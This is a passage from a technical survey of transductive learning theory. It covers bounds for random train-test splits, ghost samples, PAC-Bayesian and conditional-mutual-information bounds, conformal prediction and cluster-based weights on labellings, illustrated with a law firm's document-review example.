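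The effect also occurs in practice, in leave-one-out cross-validation, where an analyst holds out each point in turn and trains on the rest. Consider a predictor that ignores the input and outputs the mean of its training labels. In the example, it scores every held-out relevant document 4/9 and every irrelevant one 5/9, so pooling the scores ranks all the relevant documents last. The usual measure of ranking, auROC, is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Here it is 0, whereas guessing would give 0.5, and reversing the scores would give a perfect 1. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes this bias and also finds auROCs consistently below 0.5 for random forests and nearest-neighbour models.

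A data set might pair each relevant document with an irrelevant one on the same subject, with a coin flip deciding which of the two goes in the training set and which in the test set. If the learner knows this, it can label each test document with the opposite of its partner's visible label. With ten pairs, it gets all ten test labels right. A bound based on counting labellings is too weak to guarantee this, because $2^{10}$ labellings have one relevant document per pair, and the bound of $\log_2(1{,}024/0.05) \approx 14$ errors exceeds the ten documents in the test set. The learner can be certain only because it knows how the documents were paired. If partners in fact shared a label, the same method would get every test label wrong.

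Under a uniform split of the same 20 documents, each test document has its partner in the training set with probability 10/19, so the learner can determine about five of the ten test labels from their partners and must predict the rest another way.

Suppose the firm's archive lists 500 relevant documents followed by 500 irrelevant ones, and file position is one of the inputs. The rule "relevant if the position is at most 500" makes no errors on the full sample. A learner that sees 100 randomly chosen labels and cuts halfway between the last labeled relevant document and the first labeled irrelevant one makes about five errors on the other 900, on average. The random-split guarantee for this rule is correct, and the firm gets the labels it wanted. But the rule will classify the 1,001st document, which the firm adds at the end of the file, as irrelevant whatever its text. The guarantee does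 not carry over to the i.i.d. setting because the archive was sorted by label, so its documents are not independent draws.

### The ghost sample

Random splits also appear in proofs about future data, which bound $L_D(h)$, a rule's error on the whole source, using the imaginary second sample from the last section. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) introduced their version of this argument in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proving results they had drafted in 1966 and announced in 1968. A common modern version of the proof has three steps.

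1. *Imagine a second sample.* Let $S$ be the training sample and $S'$ another $m$ independent draws that nobody collects. Suppose some rule $h$ has $L_D(h) - R_S(h) > \varepsilon$. The error on $S'$ is an average of $m$ independent terms, so by Chebyshev's inequality it is at least $L_D(h) - \varepsilon/2$ with probability at least 1/2, provided $m\varepsilon^2 \ge 2$. The error on $S'$ then exceeds the error on $S$ by at least $\varepsilon/2$. So the probability of a bad rule is at most twice the probability of a large gap between the two samples.
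2. *Swap partners.* Pair the $i$th point of $S$ with the $i$th point of $S'$ and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. All $2m$ points are independent draws from one source, so the swaps don't change any probability. Now hold the $2m$ points fixed, so that only the coins are random. For one labelling, the gap is a sum of at most $m$ random signs divided by $m$, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that it reaches $\varepsilon/2$ by $e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$.
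3. *Count labellings.* With the $2m$ points fixed, the class produces at most $N_{2m}$ labellings, and the union bound covers them all.

Together the steps give

$$\Pr\big[\text{some } h \in H \text{ has } L_D(h) - R_S(h) > \varepsilon\big] \;\le\; 2\,N_{2m}\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8} .$$

The second and third steps are a transductive proof for $m$ training points and $m$ imaginary test points. The first step extends the result to future data but loosens the bound. For the thresholds on mentions of *pension* and 10,000 labelled documents, $N_{2m}$ is 20,001 and the formula bounds the gap at 10.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. Averaging over all reorderings of the $2m$ points, instead of only partner swaps, reduces this to 7.4 points. For a real test set of 10,000 documents from a random split, the Serfling bound of the last section gives 3.6 points, because it doesn't need the first step,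 which halves $\varepsilon$.

Statisticians call $S'$ the *ghost sample*, a name that *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) attributes to Luc Devroye.

### Catoni's array

Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, calls the transductive setting "a useful detour" for proofs ultimately about induction, and extends the pairs to an array with $m$ rows and $c$ columns. The first column holds the training points and the other $c - 1$ hold the test points, which Catoni calls the shadow sample. The distribution of the array is *partially exchangeable* if rotating the entries of any one row leaves it unchanged. With two columns, a rotation is a swap, so partial exchangeability becomes pairwise exchangeability.

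Catoni also replaces the list of labellings with probability distributions over rules, which are more flexible. In this PAC-Bayesian approach, the *prior* $\pi$ does not depend on which points are for training, and the learner picks the *posterior* $\rho$ after seeing the training labels. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If $\pi$ is uniform over $N$ labellings and $\rho$ puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is $\ln N$, the same quantity as in the union bound.

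In the standard inductive version, the analyst has to choose $\pi$ without seeing any data. Catoni lets it depend on the whole array, as long as rotating a row leaves it unchanged. This is the condition on lists from the last section, except that the prior may also use the arrangement in rows. For any constant $a > 0$ chosen in advance, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every posterior satisfies

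$$\Phi_a\big(\rho(R_n)\big) \;\le\; \rho(R_m) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{a\,m}, \qquad \Phi_a(p) = -\frac{1}{a}\ln\!\big(1 - (1 - e^{-a})\,p\big),$$

where $\rho(R)$ is the average error of a rule drawn from $\rho$.

The case of no training errors shows where the formula comes from. If a row of $c$ documents contains $e$ mislabelled ones, a random rotation puts a correctly labelled one in the training column with probability $1 - e/c$. The rows rotate independently, so the probability of no training errors is the product of these probabilities. For a fixed total of errors, the product is largest when the errors are spread evenly across rows, so it is at most $(1 - R_n)^m$. The law firm's 1,000 documents fill an array of 100 rows and 10 columns. At 95% confidence, a rule chosen in advance with no training errors makes at most 29 test errors, and a rule from the list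 of 1,001 labellings makes at most 94, compared with exact counts of 28 and 89.

With this small loss, the guarantee covers more designs. If the firm had ten documents from each of 100 clients, the lawyer could read one at random from each client, and the same limits would hold even though most of the splits possible under uniform sampling could never happen. In an earlier version of the work, *PAC-Bayesian Inductive and Transductive Learning* (2006), Catoni gives this wider coverage as a reason for using only some of the permutations. The resulting bounds cover points that are independent but do not all come from the same distribution.

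### Conditional mutual information

Counting labellings gives the same bound for every learner that uses the same class. Steinke and Zakynthinou instead measure how much a particular learner's output reveals about the coin tosses.

Their construction starts with a *supersample* $\tilde Z$ of $m$ pairs, all $2m$ points being independent draws from $D$. Independent fair *selector bits* $B = (B_1, \dots, B_m)$ pick one member of each pair for training, and the learner $A$ turns the selected points $\tilde Z_B$ into a rule $W$. The *conditional mutual information* (CMI) is

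$$\mathrm{CMI}_D(A) = I\big(W;\, B \,\big|\, \tilde Z\big),$$

the average amount by which $W$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$ for someone who can already see all $2m$ points. The unit here is the nat, and one bit is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. A learner that always outputs the same rule has a CMI of 0. A learner that publishes its whole training set has a CMI of $m \ln 2$, the maximum. For a loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

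$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_D(W) - R_S(W)\big]\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}_D(A)}{m}} .$$

The proof uses the coin-toss gap again. If the bits were independent of the rule, the gap $G$ between the errors on the unselected and selected points would be an average of $m$ independent terms, each with a random sign and a size of at most 1, and it would satisfy $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{tG}] \le t^2/(2m)$ for every $t$. The rule does depend on the bits, but a standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan limits the effect of that dependence, so that $t\,\mathbb{E}[G] \le \mathrm{CMI} + t^2/(2m)$. Choosing $t = \sqrt{2m\,\mathrm{CMI}}$ gives the bound.

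Earlier work used the plain mutual information $I(W; S)$ between the rule and the training sample, which can be infinite even for simple learners. For example, it is infinite for a threshold learner, whose class has $d = 1$, if the learner places its cut-off exactly on a training point drawn from a continuous distribution, because a real number drawn that way carries infinitely many bits. Once the supersample is known, a training point can carry at most one bit, namely which member of its pair it was.

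CMI also fits Catoni's framework. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, show that CMI is the smallest expected KL divergence over all priors that may depend on the pairs but not on which member of each is used for training. They call such priors "almost exchangeable", a term from a 2004 work by Audibert. When the problem has extra structure, such as a squared loss, their bounds improve from order $\sqrt{\mathrm{CMI}/m}$ to $\mathrm{CMI}/m$.

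#### How much does a learner reveal?

For every class of VC dimension $d$, some version of ERM has a CMI of at most $d \ln m + 2$. Not every version does, because one could encode the training set in its choice among equally good rules. For the thresholds and 100 training documents, this bound is 6.6 nats, and the expected gap is at most 36 percentage points.

Learners that make no training errors get a sharper bound. If the rule mislabels one member of a pair, that member must be the unselected one, so each such error reveals one bit, namely which member was selected. The expected number of errors on the $m$ unselected points is therefore at most the CMI in bits, and the expected error rate is at most $\mathrm{CMI}/(m \ln 2)$, with CMI in nats. In the threshold example this bound is 9.5%.

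The bound works less well for the learner that picks the smallest rectangle around the positive points. At most four training points determine its rule, and Steinke and Zakynthinou show that a rule determined by $k$ training points has a CMI of at most $k \ln(2m)$. For $k = 4$ and $m = 100$ the error bound is 31%, compared with $4/n$, or about 4%, from the direct argument in the hidden-label model. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization*, remove the logarithm for *stable* schemes, in which dropping a point that does not determine the rule leaves the rule unchanged. The smallest rectangle and the support vector machine are both stable schemes. For support vector machines in $p$ dimensions, their error bound is $2(p+1)/m$, which is 6% for points in the plane and $m = 100$.

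For some VC classes, no proper learner has a CMI bounded by any function of $d$. A variant called *evaluated* CMI, which measures what the losses on the supersample reveal rather than what the rule reveals, does better. For a learner that never makes training errors, the expected error tends to zero exactly when the evaluated CMI grows more slowly than $m$.

Another weakness of the framework, which Steinke and Zakynthinou acknowledge, is that CMI is an average, so it is insensitive to rare failures. A learner that outputs a harmless fixed rule with probability 99% and overfits completely the rest of the time has a CMI of only about 1% of the maximum. So the law firm would learn something about the average over many training sets, but would not get the 95% confidence that the counting bounds provide.

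#### A supersample for a fixed test set

The supersample's points are drawn independently, but the law firm's documents are not. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning and its Applications*, Tang and Liu (2023) adapt the construction to a fixed full sample with $m = u$. They pair the documents at random, then toss a coin for each pair to decide which document goes to training and which to the test set. With four documents, the pairs might be $\{2, 3\}$ and $\{1, 4\}$, and the coins might send 2 and 4 to training and 3 and 1 to the test set. There are three ways to pair four documents and four outcomes of the coins, and each of the six equal splits arises from two of the twelve combinations. A uniform split is therefore equivalent to a paired split with random partners.

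This explains the standard deviation of 0.080 in the example with 50 pairs. Under a random pairing, an average of 16.2 pairs contain exactly one of the 20 errors, and $\sqrt{16.2}/50 \approx 0.080$. Tang and Liu can therefore reuse the coin-toss argument to bound the gap between training and test error on the firm's own documents. Their bound has the same $\sqrt{2I/m}$ form, averaged over pairings. They also cover test sets whose size is a multiple of $m$, and they bound the gap using plain mutual information for uniform splits of any size.

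#### Leaving out one point, or many

A supersample can also consist of $m + 1$ points with one hidden at random, as in the hidden-label model. In *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022) measure how much information the losses on all $m + 1$ points give about which one was hidden. For a learner with no training errors, the expected error is at most this information divided by $\ln(m+1)$. Unlike many bounds, this one never exceeds 1, because the information about one of $m + 1$ positions is at most $\ln(m+1)$ nats. They use it to recover the optimal error rate for VC classes in the realizable case, which the version with pairs had not achieved.

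Even when all the losses are zero, they can provide information about which position is hidden. For example, a threshold learner might label everything up to the largest visible positive as positive. If the largest positive of all were hidden, this learner would get it wrong, so a row of zeros rules out that position.

*On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* (2022) independently proposes a measure based on the rule rather than on its losses. It takes less computation than the version with pairs, since there are only $m + 1$ hidden positions to try instead of $2^m$ settings of the bits. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) shows that this saving can come with a loose bound. In its example, a learner estimates the bias $p$ of a coin by the average of $m$ tosses, with a squared loss. The true gap is $2p(1-p)/m$,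 which is 0.0048 for $p = 0.4$ and 100 tosses. The leave-one-out bound tends to $\sqrt{H(p)/2}$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of one toss, and for $p = 0.4$ it stays near 0.58 however many tosses there are. This happens because, as with the balanced labels, anyone who knows all $m + 1$ tosses and the average of the visible ones can work out whether the hidden toss was heads.

Lu and colleagues avoid this by leaving out more points. They divide a supersample of $m + u$ points into equal blocks and draw the training points uniformly within each block. One block with $u = m$ gives a uniform split, one block with $u = 1$ gives leave-one-out, and $m$ blocks of two give the coin-toss pairs. As $u$ grows without limit, the bound approaches the older one, which uses plain mutual information.

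The choice of blocks is a trade-off. For large $m$, the single block gives a bound of about $\sqrt{I/m}$, without the factor of 2 that the pairs need, because a uniform split has half the worst-case variance of a paired one. But the information $I$ can be larger for a uniform split. With ten training and ten test points, it can be as large as $\ln 184{,}756 \approx 12.1$ nats, compared with $\ln 1{,}024 \approx 6.9$ for the pairs. Lu and colleagues say that finding the best block size is intractable in general, although particular choices give tighter bounds than earlier work in their examples.

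Other refinements replace the rule in the CMI with something simpler, because the CMI is hard to estimate when the rule has millions of parameters. Researchers have successively used the rule's predictions on the supersample, its losses, the difference between the two losses in each pair, and finally a yes-or-no version of the loss. Each replacement discards information that does not affect the gap. According to Lu and colleagues, the last version describes the gap exactly, though only for the particular loss used. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) replaces the Donsker–Varadhan step in the proof with other inequalities, which yield CMI bounds in terms of different measures of dependence.

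A more serious challenge came from convex optimisation problems on which the standard CMI bounds do not shrink as $m$ grows, even though the learners generalize. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, note that the number of parameters in these examples must grow very fast with $m$, in one case like $m^4 \log m$. They randomly project the learned parameters onto a space of much lower dimension, round the result, and bound the CMI of the rounded version, adding a term for how much projection and rounding change the generalization gap. Their bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$ on the problems where the standard bounds fail, so a large CMI can come from detail in the parameters that has almost no effect on performance on new points.

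## Can each prediction on the test set carry its own guarantee?

The bounds so far limit a rule's share of mistakes over the whole test set, and most need a hypothesis class. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, instead gives each test input a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any predictor and needs no hypothesis class. It assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping a test point with a labelled one doesn't change the joint distribution of the data.

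### From a score to a set

Suppose the law firm wants to date its letters and already has a program that guesses the year. A computer picks 99 letters at random, and a paralegal looks up their true dates. These letters are the *calibration points*, labelled points not used to train the program. In this section, $m$ counts only calibration points.

1. *Score.* Choose a number that measures how badly a label fits an input. Here it is the distance in years between the label and the program's guess.
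2. *Rank.* Compute the scores of the 99 calibration letters with their true dates, and sort them. The 90th smallest is the threshold.
3. *Keep.* For a new letter, keep every year whose score is at most the threshold. If the threshold is 4 years and the program guesses 1987, the set is 1983 to 1991.

For yes-or-no labels, a label's score could be 1 minus the probability that a program gives it. The prediction set may then contain one label, both or neither.

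This works because the 99 calibration scores and the new letter's score for its unknown true date are exchangeable. The set contains the true date exactly when its score is at most the threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration score. If there are no ties, this happens exactly when the score ranks 90th or lower among all 100, counting from the smallest. Every rank is equally likely, so the probability is 90/100. Ties can only raise it.

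For a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest of the $m$ calibration scores, with $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1) \rceil$. Without ties, the coverage is $k/(m+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by less than $1/(m+1)$. For 90% coverage with fewer than 9 calibration points, $k$ is larger than $m$, so there is no threshold and the prediction set has to contain every label.

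The same procedure can be written as a hypothesis test. The *conformal p-value* of a label is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration scores at least as large as the label's score}\}}{m+1},$$

and the set keeps the labels with $p > \alpha$.

This version, with a program trained beforehand, is *split* conformal prediction. *Full* conformal prediction needs no separate calibration points, but it has to retrain the program for every candidate label. Each time, it adds the test point with that label to the labelled data, trains on everything, and ranks the scores. If the program were trained only on the labelled points, it would usually fit them better than it fits a new one, and the threshold would be too low.

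Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, describe conformal prediction as a test of whether the labelled points and the test point, with its candidate label, are exchangeable. They use classical testing theory to rederive a known universality result, that any method with the stated coverage for every exchangeable distribution must be a form of conformal prediction. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, restates a theorem of Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman showing that the stronger assumption of independent draws adds little, since any confidence predictor valid under it can be turned into a conformal one without losing much efficiency.

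### Ten letters instead of one

The prediction set for each of ten new letters has a 90% chance of containing the letter's true date. These events are not independent, because the sets share one threshold. If the calibration letters happen to be easy to date, the threshold is too low for every new letter. The probability that all ten sets contain the true dates is therefore not necessarily $0.9^{10}$, or 34.9%, as it would be under independence.

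Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, works out the exact law by adding the test letters one at a time. The 99 calibration scores divide the number line into 100 gaps, 90 of them below the threshold, and the first test score is equally likely to land in any gap. If it lands below the threshold, it splits a gap there, so 91 of the 101 gaps are now below the threshold. The second letter therefore succeeds with probability 91/101, and so on:

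$$\Pr[\text{all ten succeed}] = \frac{90 \cdot 91 \cdots 99}{100 \cdot 101 \cdots 109} \approx 36.5\% .$$

This is a Pólya urn that starts with 90 white balls and 10 black ones. Each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour, so early successes make later ones more likely. Counting splits gives the same number. All ten sets succeed exactly when the ten largest of the 109 scores all belong to calibration letters, which happens in $\binom{99}{10}$ of the $\binom{109}{10}$ splits.

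| Sets that miss the true date, out of 10 | Urn law | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5% | 34.9% |
| 1 | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 7.0% |

The difference is small for ten letters and large for many. With 99 calibration points and 900 test points, the sets miss 90 true dates on average, with a standard deviation of 28. If the misses were independent, the standard deviation would be 9. More test points do not help, because the uncertainty comes from the threshold. According to Marques, for a very large batch of 90% sets, keeping the realized coverage within 5 percentage points of the target with 95% probability takes 128 calibration points, and keeping it within 1 percentage point takes 3,448.

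### The share of misses in a batch

A firm with 900 prediction sets wants to know how many of them are wrong. If it fixes a 90% threshold in advance, the urn law limits the misses to about 16% at 95% confidence. But the firm may look at the sets first and then decide that it would rather have narrower ones with 80% coverage. The limit doesn't cover a threshold chosen this way.

Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, prove a bound that covers all choices at once. They start from the joint distribution of all the p-values, which follows an urn model with $m+1$ colours, one for each gap between calibration scores. Every possible combination of counts of the $u$ test scores in these gaps is equally likely. So with a single calibration point, the number of test scores above it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $u$, however large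 $u$ is.

Let $M(\alpha)$ be the share of test points whose set at level $1-\alpha$ misses the true label. Then

$$\Pr\big[\text{some } \alpha \text{ has } M(\alpha) > \alpha + \lambda\big] \;\le\; \left(1 + \frac{2\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda\tau}{\sqrt{m+u}}\right) e^{-2\tau\lambda^2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{mu}{m+u} .$$

Since $1/\tau = 1/m + 1/u$, the smaller of the calibration and test sets controls the width, as in the bounds for random splits. With 99 calibration points and 900 test points, $\lambda$ is about 0.15 at 95% confidence, so the 90% prediction sets miss at most about 25% of the test labels and the 80% prediction sets miss at most about 35%.

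Part of this width comes from the inequality. The joint law does not depend on the data or the program, so a computer can simulate it by drawing $m+u$ uniform random numbers and ranking them. In this example, the exact value of $\lambda$ is roughly 0.12 to 0.13. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) builds its bounds by such simulation, and the bounds remain valid for any finite number of runs. The method can also tighten the bound over the range of thresholds that matters most to the user.

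Their main application is selection. Suppose the firm hands over only the documents for which "irrelevant" has a very small p-value. A 10% miss rate over all documents does not limit the share of irrelevant documents among those handed over. Song and colleagues bound that share for every p-value cut-off simultaneously, so the firm may choose the cut-off after seeing the results. They test the method on drug screening, where each false selection wastes a laboratory experiment.

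### One guarantee for the whole test set

Sometimes one wrong label spoils everything, as with the digits of a zip code. The goal is then a set of label combinations that contains the entire correct combination with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Vovk (2013), in *Transductive Conformal Predictors*, extends full conformal prediction to this case. (Earlier papers used the same name for ordinary full conformal prediction, which is the case $u = 1$.)

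The method tries every combination of labels for the $u$ test points, which for a five-digit zip code means 100,000 combinations. For each one, it scores how badly the labelled test set fits the training set, and compares this with the scores from every other choice of $u$ points out of all $m+u$ as the test set. The p-value is the share of choices that score at least as high, and the method keeps the combination if its p-value exceeds $\varepsilon$.

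The faster alternative is the *Bonferroni correction*, a union bound with equal shares. It computes a p-value for each label of each test point separately and keeps the labels with $p > \varepsilon/u$. For a zip code, this takes 50 p-values. Vovk compared the two methods on 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, in batches of two at the 5% level. The plots of their errors and of their ambiguous predictions, those with more than one combination, looked the same, though Bonferroni made two fewer ambiguous predictions. Vovk recommended Bonferroni only preliminarily, because the full method was too slow to test on larger batches.

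For split conformal prediction, the urn law shows why the Bonferroni correction loses so little at high confidence. With 999 calibration points, ten test points and a 95% target, Bonferroni uses the 995th smallest calibration score as its threshold. All ten test scores fall at or below that threshold with probability 95.1%. For the 994th smallest score the probability is 94.2%, so no lower calibration score would meet the target. With only 99 calibration points, Bonferroni has to keep every label once there are more than five test points. The exact law doesn't help with ten test points, because the largest calibration score exceeds all ten test scores with probability only 99/109, or 90.8%.

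The *Simes* test combines p-values to give a prediction set that is never larger than Bonferroni's and has the same guarantee. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an image of the zip code 08604. Reading the second digit as 6 has a p-value of about 0.013, and reading the fourth as 5 has one of about 0.015. Both exceed $0.05/5 = 0.01$, so Bonferroni accepts a combination with both misreadings. The Simes test also uses the second-smallest p-value, multiplied by $5/2$, which gives 0.038. This is below 0.05, so Simes rejects the combination. Bonferroni leaves eight candidate zip codes and Simes leaves six. The paper also gives a version that calibrates each label separately, which stays valid when the mix of labels in the test set differs from the mix in the calibration set.

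No method can keep the joint set small if the labels are uncertain. Behboodi, Correia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental bounds on efficiency-confidence trade-off for transductive conformal prediction* that its expected size grows at least as fast as $e^{uH}$, where $H$ is the conditional entropy of a label given its input, in nats. If even a perfect expert would be only 90% sure whether each document is relevant, then $H \approx 0.325$, and for 100 documents $e^{uH}$ is about $10^{14}$ of the $10^{30}$ possible label combinations. At high confidence, a second term in the exponent, of order $\sqrt{u}$, raises the size further. A predictor that knows the true probabilities reaches this bound up to smaller terms.

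### Scores that use the test inputs

Split conformal prediction as described so far ignores the other test inputs, but a transductive learner can use them to improve the score. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain let the predictor depend on the separate training data and on the pooled calibration and test inputs, provided that reordering the pool does not change the predictor. The scores are then exchangeable but no longer independent, and all the results above still hold. The condition rules out treating the test inputs differently from the calibration inputs, or training on the calibration labels.

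In one simulation, 5,000 training points came from one source, and 75 calibration points and 75 test points came from another whose inputs were distorted. The first method made no correction for the distortion. The second discarded the training data and trained on half of the calibration points instead. The third used the pooled inputs to align the training data with the new source. All three achieved the guaranteed coverage, but the third gave much narrower intervals.

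Unlabelled inputs can also make the threshold more stable. With few calibration points, the width of the prediction sets varies a lot between calibration samples, especially for methods that adapt the width to each input. In *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, Min, Peng and Zou (2026) learn how scores depend on inputs from a related labelled source, then average the predicted scores over many unlabelled target inputs. Using that average directly can seriously reduce coverage if the source is misleading, so they adjust it towards the distribution of the few calibration scores. A tuning parameter sets how much the method relies on the source, and relying on it more gives more stable widths but weaker coverage guarantees.

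### What coverage leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over splits and over test points. Suppose a tenth of the letters are handwritten, and the program dates typed letters well and handwritten ones badly. Sets that always contain the true date for typed letters but never for handwritten ones still have 90% coverage. The firm can fix this by calibrating separately on handwritten letters, since those are exchangeable among themselves, but it needs at least nine of them for calibration.

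This remedy cannot extend to every input. If inputs vary continuously, the labelled data almost certainly contain no copy of the test input, so we can learn nothing certain from them about the labels at that exact point. Tibshirani and colleagues rederive the consequence from a 1955 theorem by Kraft. If the set of possible labels is finite, a method with 90% coverage at each input, whatever the distribution, must keep at least 90% of the labels on average, so it can do no better than keeping every label 90% of the time and none otherwise. If the label can be any real number, the expected length of the prediction set is infinite.

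Errors can also be concentrated among the predictions people care about, even when overall coverage is high. Suppose half of the firm's documents get the set {relevant, irrelevant}, which is always right but uninformative. If the other half get a single label and overall coverage is 90%, 20% of those single labels are wrong.

The score determines how informative the sets are. A program that guesses years at random still gives 90% coverage, but its sets may span most of the archive's history. Tibshirani and colleagues show that, when the distribution is known, scoring each label by the inverse of its probability density given the input keeps the most likely labels and gives the smallest sets on average. The firm has to estimate that density, so it still needs a good predictor.

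## How can the unlabelled test inputs tighten a bound?

The counting bounds for random splits let a learner divide the failure probability unequally among the labellings on its list. A learner that looks at all $n$ inputs before it sees any labels can give larger shares to the labellings it finds plausible, which tightens the bound for them.

### Weights on labellings

Give each labelling $h$ a weight $p(h)$, with weights that add up to at most 1. The union bound then allows $h$ a failure probability of $p(h)\,\delta$. With these shares in place of equal ones, the Serfling bound takes its general form, the main explicit bound of Derbeko and colleagues. For a loss between 0 and $B$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the split, every $h$ satisfies

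$$R_u \le R_m + B\sqrt{\frac{m+u}{u}\cdot\frac{u+1}{u}\cdot\frac{\ln\frac{1}{p(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}} .$$

Each labelling now has its own penalty, $\ln(1/p(h))$, in place of the shared $\ln N$. The penalty is 0.7 for a labelling with half the total weight and 13.8 for one with a millionth of it. The exact count also works with weights if it rules out every number of errors $k$ for which the observed training result has probability at most $p(h)\,\delta$.

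Like the lists, the weights may depend on all the inputs but not on the split. The weights are the prior in PAC-Bayesian terms, and *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications* (2014) identifies this freedom as the conceptual difference from induction. *Error Bounds for Transductive Learning via Compression and Clustering* (Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir, 2003) has the learner choose the weights after seeing the inputs and before seeing the labels. Strictly, only the information the learner uses matters, not when it uses it. A program that groups the firm's documents after the lawyer has finished still gives valid weights if it would have produced the same groups whichever 100 documents the lawyer had read. The weights are not valid if the program builds its groups around the lawyer's 100 documents, or if someone adjusts it until the groups match the labels.

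### Clusters

Suppose a program sorts the 1,000 documents into five groups by vocabulary. The learner considers only labellings that treat all documents in a group alike. There are $2^5 = 32$ of them, so each gets weight $1/32$ and costs $\ln 32 \approx 3.5$. The lawyer then labels 100 random documents, and the learner gives each group the majority label of the lawyer's documents in it. At 95% confidence the test error exceeds the training error by at most

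$$\sqrt{\frac{1000}{900}\cdot\frac{901}{900}\cdot\frac{3.47 + 3.00}{200}} \approx 0.19 .$$

For a class of VC dimension 10, Sauer's lemma allows up to $(100e)^{10}$ labellings of the same documents. The logarithm of that number is about 56, so the formula adds 57 percentage points instead of 19. The table gives the largest number of errors on the 900 test documents that each list allows when there are no training errors.

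| List of labellings | Cost | Exact count | Serfling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, chosen in advance | 0 | 28 | 116 |
| Constant on five clusters | 3.5 | 59 | 170 |
| 1,001 thresholds on *pension* | 6.9 | 89 | 211 |
| VC dimension 10 (Sauer's cap) | 56.1 | 423 | 515 |

The best number of clusters is not known in advance, so Derbeko and colleagues run the clustering program for every number of clusters from 1 to a maximum $c$. They give weight $2^{-\tau}/c$ to each labelling that is constant on each of the $\tau$ clusters. The weight enters the bound through its negative logarithm, $\tau\ln 2 + \ln c$ (they round $\tau\ln 2$ up to $\tau$). The bound holds for all the clusterings at once, so the learner may look at the training errors and keep the clustering with the best bound. With $c = 20$, the bound adds 22.9 percentage points to the training error for five clusters and 26.8 for ten, so ten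 clusters give a better bound only if they lead to at least four fewer errors on the 100 labelled documents. Trying $k$ clustering programs adds only $\ln k$ to the negative logarithm.

This helps only if the clusters are related to relevance. Suppose each of the five groups contains 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant documents. Then all 32 labellings are wrong on exactly 500 of the 1,000 documents. Majority voting will fit the lawyer's labels a little better than chance, with a training error of about 42%, but the test error will be about 51%. The bound on the test error is 42% plus 19 points, or 61%, which is valid but useless to the firm.

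A firm can hedge by putting half the weight on the cluster labellings and half on the 1,001 thresholds. This halves the weight of each candidate, which adds $\ln 2$ to its $\ln(1/\text{weight})$ term in the bound. With no training errors, the exact limit rises from 59 to 65 for a cluster labelling and from 89 to 95 for a threshold. If the clusters turn out to be useless, the firm's limit is only 6 higher than if it had put all the weight on thresholds.

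### Random rules and a family of bounds

The same weights work for learners that choose a distribution $\rho$ over rules, as in Catoni's PAC-Bayesian bound, with a penalty of $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)$. *PAC-Bayesian Theory for Transductive Learning* (Bégin, Germain and colleagues, 2014) proposes a family of such bounds for the transductive setting, some adapted from inductive bounds and others new, and compares their behaviour.

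One recipe shows where such a family comes from. Pick any convex function $\Delta(a, b)$ that measures how far a training error $a$ is from a full-sample error $b$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\rho$ satisfies

$$\Delta\big(\rho(R_m),\, \rho(R_n)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p) + \ln(T/\delta)}{m}, \qquad T = \max_k\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{m\Delta(r/m,\;k/n)}\big],$$

where $r$ is the hypergeometric number of training errors of a rule with $k$ errors in all. The proof averages $e^{m\Delta}$ over the rules with weights $p$, which is legitimate because $p$ does not depend on the split. Markov's inequality then limits this average, and the Donsker–Varadhan inequality replaces $p$ by $\rho$ at a cost of $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)$.

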